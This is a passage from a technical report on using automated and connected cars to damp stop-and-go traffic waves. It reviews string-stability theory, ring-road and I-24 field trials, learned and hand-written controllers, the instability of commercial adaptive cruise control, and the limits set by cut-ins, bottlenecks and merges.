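Molnár and colleagues showed that, on a long open road, the share of automated cars can't be made arbitrarily small if the human drivers are string unstable. As the number *n* of human drivers behind each automated car increases without limit, |*F*|ⁿ goes to infinity at some frequency. The automated car can't cancel this unless *G* is zero at that frequency, which would mean ignoring the car in front. If the human drivers are string stable, this limit doesn't apply, but automated cars aren't needed to stabilize the traffic.

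This doesn't contradict the theorems about rings. For a ring of any given size, there is a controller that stabilizes it, but larger rings need more extreme controllers, and no single controller works for every size. An automated car that slows down on a ring also eventually slows every other car, including the one in front, whereas on a straight road it falls behind the car in front and splits the line in two.

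Molnár and colleagues simulated a line of 12 cars in which the leader brakes and then speeds up again, and human drivers react 0.8 seconds late. When every fourth car was automated, the last car slowed about as much as the leader. They think stability is hard to achieve when about 10 percent of cars or fewer are automated, if those cars respond only to traffic ahead.

Their remedy is to let the automated car respond to the traffic behind it as well. One human-driven car further back carries a radio that reports its speed, and the automated car's controller gains an extra term:

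extra acceleration = β_B × (speed of the connected car behind − own speed)

This closes a loop. The automated car's motion passes through the human drivers to the connected car, and the radio brings the result back, so the cars form what Molnár and colleagues call a virtual ring. Write *G*₊ for the automated car's response to the car ahead and *G*₋ for its response to the connected car *N* places behind. The wobble at the back of the line, relative to the one at the front, is then

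*G*₊*F*ᴺ / (1 − *G*₋*F*ᴺ)

Without the radio, the ratio would be *GF*ᴺ, which grows without limit as the line gets longer. With the radio, *F*ᴺ also appears in the denominator, so for a very long line it would level off near the size of *G*₊/*G*₋.

However, the loop has to be stable, meaning that disturbances circulating in it must die out, as on a real ring. Each unstable driver in between makes this harder. In Molnár and colleagues' stability charts for a gentle response to the gap, no settings damp every frequency once there are four human drivers behind the automated car. When the automated car has nobody in front and doesn't have to keep a gap, such settings exist for up to at least ten drivers.

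The method still helped in a simulation with ten cars behind the automated one. Every following car braked less than the leader, although only one of the 12 cars was automated (about 8 percent) and two had radios (17 percent). The automated share was a third of that in the simulation without a radio. However, the simulation tested only one braking maneuver, and judging by the charts, the same line of cars would probably still amplify some other wobbles. The automated car's gap also varied more than before, although it stayed far from a collision.

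Feedback from behind makes the rule less local, because the car relies on information from ten places back. There is still no central command, and the radio needs a range of only a few hundred meters, but a second vehicle has to cooperate. The connected car at the back also brakes less and uses less energy, which gives some reason to cooperate. *Connected Cruise and Traffic Control for Pairs of Connected Automated Vehicles* (Guo, Orosz and Molnar, 2023) applies a similar idea to two automated cars that respond to each other and stabilize the human drivers between them.

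### A smaller share leaves less margin

The threshold formula is slightly too strict for a small ring, where the longest waves don't fit. Bahavarnia and Taha (2026) instead checked directly whether any wave that fits on the ring would grow. For 24 of the drivers in the worked example, with the controller's coefficients between 0.8 and 2, the formula calls for five automated cars, but the direct check showed that four were enough.

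The reduction in the required share was larger, at 61.54 percent, on a ring with 12 human drivers whose coefficients varied randomly by up to 5 percent. The formula required three automated cars, a share of 20 percent, while the direct check required only one, a share of 7.7 percent.

The ring is stable with either three automated cars or one, but only barely with one. Bahavarnia and Taha compared the two cases using the real stability radius, the size of the smallest change to the whole system's coefficients that would make it unstable. The radius was 0.0186 with three automated cars and 0.0014 with one, a drop of 92.47 percent. After a disturbance to one car, deviations from the steady positions were also 27.66 percent larger with one automated car than with three.

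The radius somewhat overstates the danger, because it allows for changes to the equations that no driver could cause. Much of the saving comes from the ring's small size. Without automated cars, this ring was barely unstable, consistent with the cutoff between 11 and 12 cars for such drivers, so a single automated car could stabilize it. On a long road with the same bounds on the controller, the threshold stays near 15 percent.

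A thin margin matters because nobody knows the drivers' coefficients exactly, and they probably change with weather, tiredness and the type of car. When Bahavarnia and Taha let the coefficients of 24 drivers vary by up to 15 percent, the number of automated cars needed rose from four to five. That result came from one random draw, centered on the same average driver. If all the drivers become a little less attentive to their speed at the same time, as in the case with α₂ at 1.3, a share just above the old threshold will be far too small.

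## What the stabilizing cars do, and what road trials measured

The threshold formula assumes the traffic's steady speed is known. A real stabilizing car has to work out that speed or get it from an outside source, and this mattered a great deal in the trials.

Suppose the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 10 meters per second and ten seconds at 2, for an average of 6. A follower that copies these changes passes the wave on to the cars behind it. If it instead holds a constant 6 meters per second, it covers the same distance in the same time. The gap between it and the car ahead grows by 40 meters during the fast ten seconds and shrinks by 40 meters during the slow ten. The wave doesn't reach the drivers behind it, because they are following a car that moves at constant speed.

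But a small error in the follower's speed adds up. At 6.5 meters per second, it would gain 10 meters on the car ahead in every 20-second cycle, until it had to brake and start a new wave. At 5.5, it would fall 10 meters further back each cycle and delay everyone behind it. A usable rule therefore needs a good estimate of the average speed and a way to correct the gap.

### Two rules for the controlled car

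Stern and colleagues tried two such rules. One of them, FollowerStopper, holds a target speed that somebody else chooses, unless the gap is too short for it. Three boundaries divide the possible gaps into zones, and each boundary lies at

base distance + *c*² / (2*d*)

Here *c* is the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead (zero if it isn't), and *c*²/(2*d*) is the distance it needs to lose that closing speed when braking at a rate *d*. The base distances are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 meters, with braking rates of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 meters per second squared. The commanded speed depends on the zone:

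- Beyond the outer boundary, it is the target speed, whatever the car ahead does.
- Between the outer and middle boundaries, it slides from the target down to the speed of the car ahead.
- Between the middle and inner boundaries, it slides from there down to zero.
- Inside the inner boundary, it is zero.

When both cars are moving at the same speed, FollowerStopper holds its target speed as long as the gap is more than 6 meters. When it is closing on the car ahead at 3 meters per second, it starts to slow at 15 meters and commands a full stop at 7.5. Its speed therefore doesn't depend on the car ahead most of the time, but it still reacts when it has to, which a linear rule with fixed coefficients can't do.

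The averaging controller needs no outside help. It takes the average of the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds, about the time of one lap on the test track. A much shorter window would fall mostly inside the wave or mostly outside it, and the average would rise and fall with the wave. The controller then adds an allowance for catching up:

target = average speed + (1 m/s) × (gap − 7) / 23

The allowance is zero for gaps below 7 meters and stays at 1 meter per second for gaps above 30 meters. When the gap gets short, the controller gives more weight to the speed of the car ahead and less to this target. Below a safety distance of at least 4 meters, it matches the speed of the car ahead.

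### One controlled car on a 260-meter ring

Stern and colleagues ran three experiments, two with 21 cars and one with 22. University employees drove all but the controlled car and were told to drive as if in rush hour and to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" if a gap opened. These instructions kept them from smoothing out the wave, but probably also made them less stable than ordinary drivers.

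In Experiment A, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. FollowerStopper began controlling one car's speed at 126 seconds, and the researchers then changed its target speed in steps. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of all the cars' speeds.

| Period in Experiment A | Spread of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (liters per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Throughput (cars per hour) |
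|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, no control | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| Target 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| Target 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| Target 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| Target 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| Target 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| Controller off | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

A target speed of 7.5 meters per second almost exactly matched the speed of the traffic. Compared with the uncontrolled wave, the spread of speeds was 80.8 percent lower, fuel use was 42.5 percent lower, and throughput was 14.1 percent higher. At 8.0 meters per second, the controlled car was too fast for the traffic, so it kept closing the gap ahead and braking. Waves came back, and much of the benefit was lost.

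Waves also returned after the controller was turned off, but they hadn't regained their full size when the experiment ended 104 seconds later. Throughput was higher in that last period than in any other, so traffic was still benefiting from the stabilizing car even as the waves grew back.

In Experiment B, a trained driver did the same job without automation. An observer calculated the average speed of the previous lap and told the driver to hold it unless safety required going slower. The spread of speeds fell by 49.5 percent, from 2.36 to 1.19 meters per second, and throughput rose by 9.8 percent. When the driver went back to closing gaps like everyone else, the spread rose to 2.25 and fuel use returned to almost exactly its earlier level. This reversal is perhaps the clearest evidence that the one car caused the improvement. Since a person was driving, the experiment also shows that the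 benefit came from the rule.

The averaging controller, the only fully local rule in the trial, ran in Experiment C with 22 cars. It cut the spread by 54.7 percent and fuel use by 28.1 percent. A second wave formed while it was active, but the controller damped it. It was also the only rule that reduced throughput, which fell by 2.5 percent, from 1,755 to 1,711 cars per hour. The same ring had carried 2,160 before the wave appeared. The controller removed most of the stopping and starting but recovered none of the lost speed. One likely reason is that it averaged its own speed during the wave, when it was slow, and then kept to that average apart from the small allowance for catching up.

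The effects were large, but the trial was small. Each rule had one run of at most ten minutes, and the headline figures compare the uncontrolled wave with the best period of control, which in Experiment A lasted 55 seconds. The ring also made it unusually easy to save fuel. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the ring had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times what is typical on real freeways.

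### Controllers that learn a rule in simulation

FollowerStopper needs someone to supply the right speed, and the averaging controller settles at a slow one. Reinforcement learning can search for a rule that avoids both problems. A program drives a simulated car, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behavior to collect more reward. Alexandre Bayen's laboratory at Berkeley built Flow, an open-source package that connects this technique to traffic simulators. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the laboratory used Flow to train a controller that reproduced the ring result.

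The reward has to describe smooth traffic in a form that the program can calculate at every step. On a simulated ring, this is fairly easy. Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, used

reward = −0.005 × (own speed − steady speed)² − 0.1 × (acceleration)²

The steady speed follows from the number of cars and the length of the ring. The program uses it to score the car during training, but the car's only inputs are its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed, at five moments two seconds apart. The car therefore has to learn behavior that leads to the steady speed without receiving that speed as an input.

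A controller trained this way on a small ring may work badly on a road, because it can learn to rely on the car's influence on the traffic ahead, which the car wouldn't have on an open highway. Kreidieh and colleagues therefore started with one automated car on a short ring, then moved the learned behavior to a ring twice as long with two automated cars, and so on. They also inserted and removed cars at random to imitate lane changes. Both steps improved the results on a simulated multi-lane highway.

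Outside the ring road, nobody knows the steady speed in advance, so choosing a reward is harder. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe five versions of a controller for Interstate 24 (I-24) near Nashville in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. They trained it in a single-lane simulator in which the leading car replayed a real recorded trip.

Version one's reward penalized the controlled car's own fuel use and acceleration. In simulation, the cars opened huge gaps and then crashed, because a crash spared them further penalties. Version two added a constant bonus for every step and a penalty for extreme gaps. Crashes continued, and even when the controlled car saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not. Version three penalized the fuel use of the controlled car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it. The crashes stopped and the group's average fuel economy rose by 20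 percent, but the controlled car always stayed at the largest gap allowed. Version four used a small penalty on the gap and a target speed from a central server, which together brought the gaps down to a reasonable size.

Version three also received the recent speeds of the car ahead and trained over a longer horizon, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement. But that reward was the first to depend on the drivers behind the car. Smoothing their driving is a different goal from saving the car's own fuel, and a controller that learns only to save fuel may do little for other drivers.

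Learned controllers beat hand-written ones in some tests but not others. On a simulated stretch of the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles, with 10 percent of cars automated, a learned controller cut average fuel use by 25 percent without reducing throughput. It did better than the hand-written FollowerStopper under the conditions it had trained on. In slower and faster traffic, it did about as well as FollowerStopper with the correct target speed, although it had no target speed and used only local observations.

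The comparison for I-24 was closer. Jang and colleagues simulated traffic with 4 percent automated cars and included Microaccel, a rival controller that another part of the team had developed. In traffic with a stop-and-go wave, the learned controller chosen for the road cut fuel use per mile by 17 to 23 percent, compared with 12 to 15 percent for the best version of Microaccel. But at a bottleneck, the learned controller saved about 3 percent and the best version of Microaccel 4 to 5 percent. This was partly because the chosen controller combined two others. One saved more at the bottleneck but slowed free-flowing traffic by 28 to 34 percent, so the team used it only below 60 miles per hour and switched to a much less active one above that speed.

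The same group also tested how much a car gains from information about traffic further ahead. A hand-written controller with live data about the whole road cut energy use by an average of 16.6 percent across ten simulated scenarios. A neural network trained to imitate it, using only the car's own speed and data about the car in front, cut energy use by 14.5 percent. If that holds on real roads, a car can get most of the savings without information about traffic further ahead.

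All of these savings come from simulations that use a formula to model human drivers. Real cars also differ in ways that a simulator may miss. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) varies the mass, air resistance, engine response and tire grip of its simulated cars, aiming to make learned controllers easier to transfer to real vehicles.

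### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, which included members of the ring and Flow teams, put 100 automated cars into the morning rush hour on I-24. This trial, the MegaVanderTest, was the largest of its kind at the time. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) uses both this trial and the ring trial as examples of steering a large population through a few of its members. Piccoli, who helped run both trials, argues that such control should act on few agents and use as little information as possible.

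The MegaVanderTest met the first of these aims better than the second. Lee and colleagues describe a system with two layers. A central server, the Speed Planner, estimated the state of the traffic and sent each car a target speed over the cellular network. A controller in each car combined this target with data from the car's own sensors. The cars didn't communicate with one another, but most of them weren't using a purely local rule, because they followed the server's advice.

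The planner's main data source was a commercial feed that gave one average speed for all lanes over about half a mile, usually three minutes late. A wave moving backwards at 20 km/h, as on the Japanese ring, travels a kilometer in three minutes. The automated cars also reported their own speeds every second, which helped supply detail the feed lacked.

The fleet consisted of Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. On the Toyotas, the controller could set the acceleration directly. On the Nissans, which made up most of the fleet, it could only set the factory cruise control's maximum speed and choose one of its three following gaps, of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The learned controller on the Nissans didn't receive the distance to the car ahead, because the team wanted it to work on as many car models as possible. The factory system still used that distance to keep the car safe.

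According to Jang and colleagues, more than 80 Nissans ran ordinary cruise control on Monday of the trial week, and bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. The learned controller ran on most of the fleet from Wednesday, but the planner's server went offline for about ten minutes that day and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. Friday was the only day that 100 Nissans ran the controller without a reported fault.

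A hundred cars are also few on a highway that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, expected automated cars to make up 1 to 3 percent of traffic, or one for every 30 to 100 human drivers. Automated cars account for about 1 percent of the data points recorded in both directions over the whole week. That share is below the 4 percent in the team's own simulations, and well below the 5 to 15 percent that seems realistic based on the threshold formula.

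### What the cameras recorded

*I-24 MOTION* (2023) describes a system of 276 cameras on roadside poles that filmed every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the highway. Software then turned the video into a record of each vehicle's position over time, so researchers could look for effects on drivers who were not part of the trial.

The clearest result concerns one Toyota in the third of four lanes on the Wednesday morning. Hayat and colleagues gave it a hand-written controller that calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest:

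- One keeps the car slow enough to stop safely even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can.
- One moves the car towards a target speed, which can come from the planner or from the average speed of the car ahead over roughly one wave.
- One anticipates the car ahead, and brakes as gently as safety allows when that car slows down.

The ring controller based its target on the controlled car's own average speed, so a car that had become too slow would keep a slow target. Averaging the speed of the car ahead avoids this weakness, but a similar problem can still arise if the radar loses that car. The controller then keeps using an old, low speed, and the controlled car may never get close enough for the radar to find the car ahead again. To address this, the team let the assumed gap grow until the controlled car sped up.

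As the Toyota passed through one stop-and-go wave, the variance of speeds was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 meters of traffic in front of it and 9.4 m²/s² over the 400 meters behind, a drop of 52 percent. The ring trial measured spread, which is the square root of variance. By that measure, the drop was 31 percent, from about 4.4 to 3.1 meters per second, compared with 50 to 81 percent on the ring.

The effect faded with distance. Compared with the traffic in front of the Toyota, the variance was 52 percent lower over the first 600 meters behind it, 22 percent lower over the first 1,000 meters, and 5 percent higher over the first 1,400 meters. This fits the theory that a disturbance starts to grow again behind each stabilizing car. If the cars in that lane were 20 to 30 meters apart, front to front, 600 meters would hold 20 to 30 of them, which is close to the 22 drivers in the worked example.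 But at a share of 1 to 3 percent, the automated cars in a lane would be roughly 0.7 to 3 kilometers apart, so much of the traffic would have been too far behind one to benefit.

One car and one wave are weak evidence. Traffic behind the Toyota might have been calmer for some other reason, although the same wave continued undamped in the far-left lane, which had no automated car. The Toyota also couldn't absorb the whole wave, and it had to slow down when it caught up with the slowest part.

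For the fleet as a whole, it is harder to say what would have happened without the automated cars. Jang and colleagues considered traffic too different from day to day for a direct comparison, so they sorted vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active automated car, using data from Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 a.m. Average speed and the spread of speeds both increased steadily with distance. Using Friday's data, they also compared slower traffic up to 300 meters behind an automated car with slower traffic 300 to 600 meters behind. A measure of how widely speeds and accelerations varied together was 10.23 for the nearer group and 14.40 for the farther one, which means the nearer group would cover an area about 16 percent smaller on a plot of speed against acceleration.

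Successful smoothing should produce that pattern, but it may have other causes. The automated cars drove more slowly to open up gaps, which also slowed the vehicles behind them, and slower traffic may vary less even without smoothing. Lower speed could also explain the fuel results. Estimated fuel use was lower close behind an automated car, but Jang and colleagues calculated it as a rate at each moment, not per mile. A slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it drives no more smoothly, but it also takes longer to arrive.

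Jang and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary, and this seems right. The trial gives fairly good evidence that one well-designed car can calm traffic for several hundred meters behind it, but much weaker evidence that 100 such cars improved traffic on I-24 overall. It also doesn't settle whether learned controllers are better than hand-written ones, since the two kinds ran on different cars and the analyses used different measures.

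### How much there is to save

Ji and colleagues calculated how much pollution the waves cause. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data recorded by the I-24 cameras in 2024. For each trip, they computed a smoother version with the same start, end and travel time. The smoother car could never overtake the original one or fall more than a set distance behind it. They then used a standard US government model to estimate the emissions of both.

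With a limit of 0.1 miles (about 160 meters), passenger cars would emit 9.80 to 14.08 percent less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane. Nitrogen oxides would fall by 29 to 36 percent. Carbon dioxide from heavy trucks would fall more, by about 26 to 32 percent, because speeding up a heavy vehicle again takes so much energy.

These figures are calculated, and no automated car took part. The method smooths each trip separately, with full knowledge of what lies ahead, so the result is closer to what perfect smoothing could achieve than to what a 5 percent share of automated cars would. The 42.5 percent fuel saving on the ring is three to four times the largest saving available to the average car on I-24.

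It also raises a doubt about the MegaVanderTest. Ji and colleagues list the learned controllers as having cut carbon dioxide by 12 to 16 percent in the field, about as much as their own estimate for smoothing every trip almost perfectly. The two estimates use different emission models and different days, so they needn't agree. But the traffic behind the automated cars was far from perfectly smooth, and part of the apparent saving probably came from lower speeds.

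The severity of the waves affects the saving more than the size of the gap does. Limiting the gap to 0.02 miles, or 32 meters, would still cut carbon dioxide emissions by 6 to 11 percent. This is useful for real controllers because other drivers tend to move into large gaps. The daily average saving ranged from about 2.5 percent, when an accident or other incident had closed several lanes, to about 17 percent on days with only light waves. In very slow traffic, the smoothed trips sometimes produced more emissions than the real ones, because no reasonable gap is long enough to absorb a deep, lasting slowdown. Stabilizing cars are therefore likely to achieve most if they reach a wave while it is still small.

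## Why automated cars can fail to calm traffic or make it worse

Researchers designed the controllers in the ring trial and the MegaVanderTest to damp traffic waves. Most automated cars on the road instead run adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps to a speed the driver has set or, behind slower traffic, a time gap the driver has chosen. ACC is meant to make driving easier, and it may or may not damp waves.

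### Seven cruise control systems

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car followed set speed patterns, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph, and the test car followed it with ACC on. Manufacturers don't publish their control software, so the team fitted a simple rule to the recorded speeds:

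acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − η − *T* × own speed) + *k*₂ × (speed of car in front − own speed)

Here *T* is the time gap and η is the gap at a standstill. The rule also includes a sensor delay, so the car responds to where the car in front was up to a second earlier.

Without the delay, this is the linear driver from the string stability analysis, with α₁ = *k*₁, α₂ = *k*₁*T* + *k*₂ and α₃ = *k*₂. The condition for string stability then becomes

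*T* × (*k*₁*T* + 2*k*₂) ≥ 2

The left side ranges from 0.30 to 0.89 for the fitted values, so every car fails by a wide margin at both its shortest and longest gap settings. Gunter and colleagues, who included the delay, also found all seven cars unstable at both settings.

They then tested one car model directly. Seven identical cars with ACC on the closest setting followed a leader at 50 mph, and the leader slowed to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, until the last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, and the system handed control back to the driver. The dip grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average of about 23 percent per car, whereas the human drivers in the worked example enlarged a wobble by at most 2.4 percent. The dip was larger than the fitted model had predicted, so the calculations may understate the problem.

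These cars follow a steady leader well enough, and their gentle responses help make them comfortable. The model in the platoon test has *k*₂ = 0.338 per second. If the car in front is 2 meters per second slower, this term makes the car brake at about 0.7 meters per second squared, which a passenger would barely feel. To meet the stability condition at the same time gap, *k*₂ would have to be about 1.2, and the same speed difference would cause braking at 2.4 meters per second squared. A car that responds gently, like a driver who reacts late, must later go slower than its leader to compensate. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews the tests and gives the same explanation, that manufacturers put comfort first, which makes the systems slow to respond.

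In the platoon model, the fitted delay of 0.95 seconds also raises the largest amplification factor from about 1.13 to 1.28. Orosz and colleagues had assumed delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for computer-controlled cars, but the fitted delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds, and several were close to the fitting method's 1-second limit.

The stabilizing car that could offset 22 human drivers in the worked example could not offset even one of these ACC cars at the wobble they amplify most, which repeats about every 35 seconds. More than half of the traffic would therefore have to be stabilizing cars. Stabilizing cars that reacted even less to the car in front could make up a smaller share, but they would need more room.

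### Do newer cars do better?

There is less evidence from newer cars, but it mostly agrees. In November 2023, researchers from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre drove three cars with recent driver assistance for about 3,000 km in Germany. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas et al., 2024) reports that one of them couldn't hold a constant speed even when the car ahead did. Its speed rose and fell by about 0.9 meters per second either way, with a period of 27 seconds. This is a more basic failure than string instability, because the car started a wave itself instead of amplifying a disturbance from the car ahead.

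Another recent car reacts to the vehicle two places ahead as well as the one directly in front. In simulations, *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (2022) found that this could make ACC string stable in many situations without communication between cars. But *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* (2024) found that the commercial version improved string stability by only about 10 percent. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) still described some production systems as amplifying disturbances, although it relied on earlier tests.

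The 2019 finding probably still holds for ordinary ACC, but it doesn't apply to all automated cars. Korbmacher and colleagues cite road tests in which cars that communicated by radio were string stable, while the same kind of cars with ordinary ACC were not. They also cite data showing that several commercial systems became stable at long time gaps, unlike the seven 2018 models.

It is less clear whether ACC is worse than human driving. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) analyzed proving-ground data from 2019 in which commercial ACC was string unstable, while 87.5 percent of the estimates for manual driving were in the stable range. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026), Zhou, Jin and colleagues had 25 people drive in a line in Hefei, China, and no stop-and-go waves formed. Six waves formed when the researchers simulated a line of ACC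 cars. They think people damp disturbances by leaving disproportionately more room above a certain speed, whereas ACC keeps a nearly constant time gap.

However, this compares real people with simulated machines, and people on ring roads have produced waves many times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the simulated waves raised fuel use by a factor of 2.7 to 5, which seems high, since cars in the full wave on the ring used about 1.7 times as much fuel as in the smoothest period. Gunter and colleagues tested a 2015 electric car and found that its ACC was string unstable but still damped some disturbances in simulated lines of moderate length. An unstable system may therefore improve traffic in which people drive even less steadily. The safest conclusion is that replacing human drivers with today's ACC can't be relied on to remove waves.

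### Cut-ins and lane changes

Even a well-designed stabilizing car needs space ahead of it, and other drivers may take that space. Suppose it travels at 20 meters per second with a gap of 40 meters, and a 5-meter car moves into the middle, leaving a gap of 17.5 meters. To restore the original gap, the stabilizing car has to drive 1 meter per second slower than the traffic ahead for more than 20 seconds. Everyone behind it has to slow down too, so it creates the kind of disturbance it was supposed to absorb.

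Kreidieh and colleagues tested their ring-trained controllers in 5 percent of the cars on a simulated mile of the I-210 freeway. Controllers trained without lane changes followed too closely when a wave was forming ahead and regularly passed it on. Those trained with about as many lane changes as the real freeway has removed the vast majority of waves.

When trained with four times as many lane changes, the controllers still prevented most stops, but they left very large gaps even in light traffic. Average speed and throughput both fell. A designer who measured only how long cars stood still would have missed these losses.

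Commercial systems also have trouble with cut-ins. AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) tested driver assistance in five 2024 models in heavy traffic and found that drivers frequently had to intervene. It recommends that manufacturers improve the response to cut-ins. The evaluation didn't measure waves, but interventions can cause them. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) found that speed dropped sharply when drivers took over from automation, and that the disturbance spread through five simulated human-driven cars behind.

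Lane changes can also break up a group of cooperating cars. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a trial in which the drivers of seven ACC cars tried to stay together for almost 500 km on public roads. Other drivers kept cutting in, and groups of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk collisions.

### When the gap is too small or the road is full

A stabilizing car that holds a constant speed absorbs a slowdown by letting its gap shrink. The distance it needs is

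(own speed − speed of the car in front) × duration of the slowdown

If an automated car keeps driving at 10 meters per second while the car in front stops for 10 seconds, it uses up 100 meters of its gap. A 30-second stop uses up 300 meters. Few drivers would leave that much room, and others would fill it if they did. A car with a usable gap of 40 meters could hold its speed for only four seconds before it had to brake. From then on it would pass on most of the wave, however good its controller was. The linear threshold formula doesn't capture this limit, because it assumes that every disturbance is small enough for the gap to absorb.

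A car could slow down earlier to build up a larger gap before the wave arrives, a technique known as jam-absorption driving. But slowing down early disturbs the traffic behind and causes new waves. *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (2025) proposes using additional cars to damp them.

An automated car with too high a target speed also closes the gap ahead of it, so waves returned on the ring when the target was only half a meter per second too fast.

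Smoothing also can't remove a queue at a bottleneck that receives more cars than it can let through. If 2,000 cars an hour arrive at a lane closure that lets 1,800 through, the queue grows by 200 cars an hour even if every driver is steady. Stabilizing cars may make the wait less jerky and recover some throughput if stopping and starting had reduced it, but they can't raise throughput above the road's capacity.

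Automated cars may also reduce a road's capacity if they keep longer gaps than human drivers. At 20 meters per second, with cars 5 meters long and a standstill gap of 2 meters, a lane carries about 2,320 cars an hour if everyone keeps a time gap of 1.2 seconds. With a gap of 2 seconds, it carries about 1,530, a third less. If only 5 percent of cars keep the longer gap, the loss is about 2.5 percent, which smoother traffic could easily offset. Real ACC may already reduce capacity. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a study of four car models in which ACC left more space than human drivers in saturated traffic.

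### Who pays for smoothing

On a ring, a stabilizing car eventually catches up with the drivers it has calmed and shares the benefit, but on an open road the benefit goes mostly to the drivers behind it. The stabilizing car gets a smoother ride, but other cars overtake it. In the example with the 40-meter gap, each car that cuts in and stays there delays it by a little over one second. Thirty such cars would delay it by about half a minute, which might be enough for an impatient owner to turn the system off.

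A car can also disrupt the traffic behind it while barely being affected itself. Donà and colleagues calculated that the oscillation in their test car's speed raised its own fuel use by only about 1 percent. They then simulated lines of ACC cars behind a leader with the same oscillation. In a line of 5 cars, the typical strength of acceleration and braking rose by 50 percent. In a line of 20, it rose by 111 percent and throughput fell by 1.5 percent. The simulation could exaggerate the effect, because real cars may ignore small changes in the leader's speed. But on the road, the car behind the oscillating one also failed to damp the oscillation. The manufacturer would have little commercial reason to fix the fault, because it mainly affects other manufacturers' customers.

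The car that monitors two vehicles ahead fits this pattern. When it reacted to the second vehicle, its smallest time to collision was twice as long, a large benefit for the buyer. String stability, which helps the people behind, hardly changed, so manufacturers seem to improve what their customers can notice.

In the training runs for the I-24 controller, traffic as a whole saved fuel only after the reward included the cars behind. This is close to a direct comparison between cars trained only for their own benefit and cars trained to benefit other traffic too.

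Regulation is one possible answer. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a proposal for technical requirements that would make ACC string stable, and Donà and colleagues want rules for driver assistance systems as well as for fully automated cars. If every manufacturer had to meet the same standard, none would lose customers by being the only one to offer a firmer, less comfortable response. Human drivers could still cut in, so owners of the stabilizing cars would remain at some disadvantage.

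### Tasks that need almost every car

Some traffic problems hardly improve until nearly all cars cooperate. *Optimal Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles at Roundabouts* (Zhao, Malikopoulos and Rios-Torres, 2017) simulated a single-lane roundabout near capacity, with 800 cars an hour arriving on each of two roads. Cars from one road had to merge into the stream from the other. Each automated car joined a shared electronic queue 300 meters before the roundabout, calculated when the merging area would be free, and adjusted its speed to arrive then without stopping.

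| Share of automated cars | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time saved | 4% | 11% | 16% | 51% |
| Delay avoided | 15% | 35% | 45% | 100% |
| Fuel saved | 1% | 5% | 8% | 35% |

Automating the last fifth of the cars saved more than twice as much travel time as automating the first four-fifths. Zhao and colleagues explain that a single human driver who stops to wait for a gap also stops the automated cars behind, and that the resulting queue is hard to clear with so much traffic already circulating. Malikopoulos (2023), in *Addressing Mixed Traffic Through Platooning of Vehicles*, reports that in a simulated highway merge, fuel use improved only when every car was automated.

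Cars can compensate for one another when damping a wave, but not at a merge. If human drivers each enlarge a wobble by 2 percent, one stabilizing car further back can undo the harm done by many of them. At a merge, each car needs a free slot at the right time, and an automated car at the back of the line can't restore a slot that a car ahead has missed. Merging therefore depends on how often there are unbroken runs of cooperating cars. If automated cars make up 80 percent of traffic and are randomly mixed in, only about 11 percent of groups of ten consecutive cars contain no human driver. At 50 percent, about one group in a thousand does.

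The roundabout result applies to traffic near capacity. In lighter traffic, the gaps are usually long enough for human drivers to merge without stopping, so automated cars can improve less and one driver can also disrupt less. The controller was also fairly crude in mixed traffic, switching off whenever an automated car came too close to a human-driven one.

A method designed for mixed traffic might therefore need a smaller share. Malikopoulos proposes that an automated car slow down until the human drivers behind it have closed up into a compact group, which can then pass through the merge together. If the last driver has a surplus gap of *d* meters and the automated car brakes steadily at *u* meters per second squared, closing up takes

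√(2*d*/*u*) seconds

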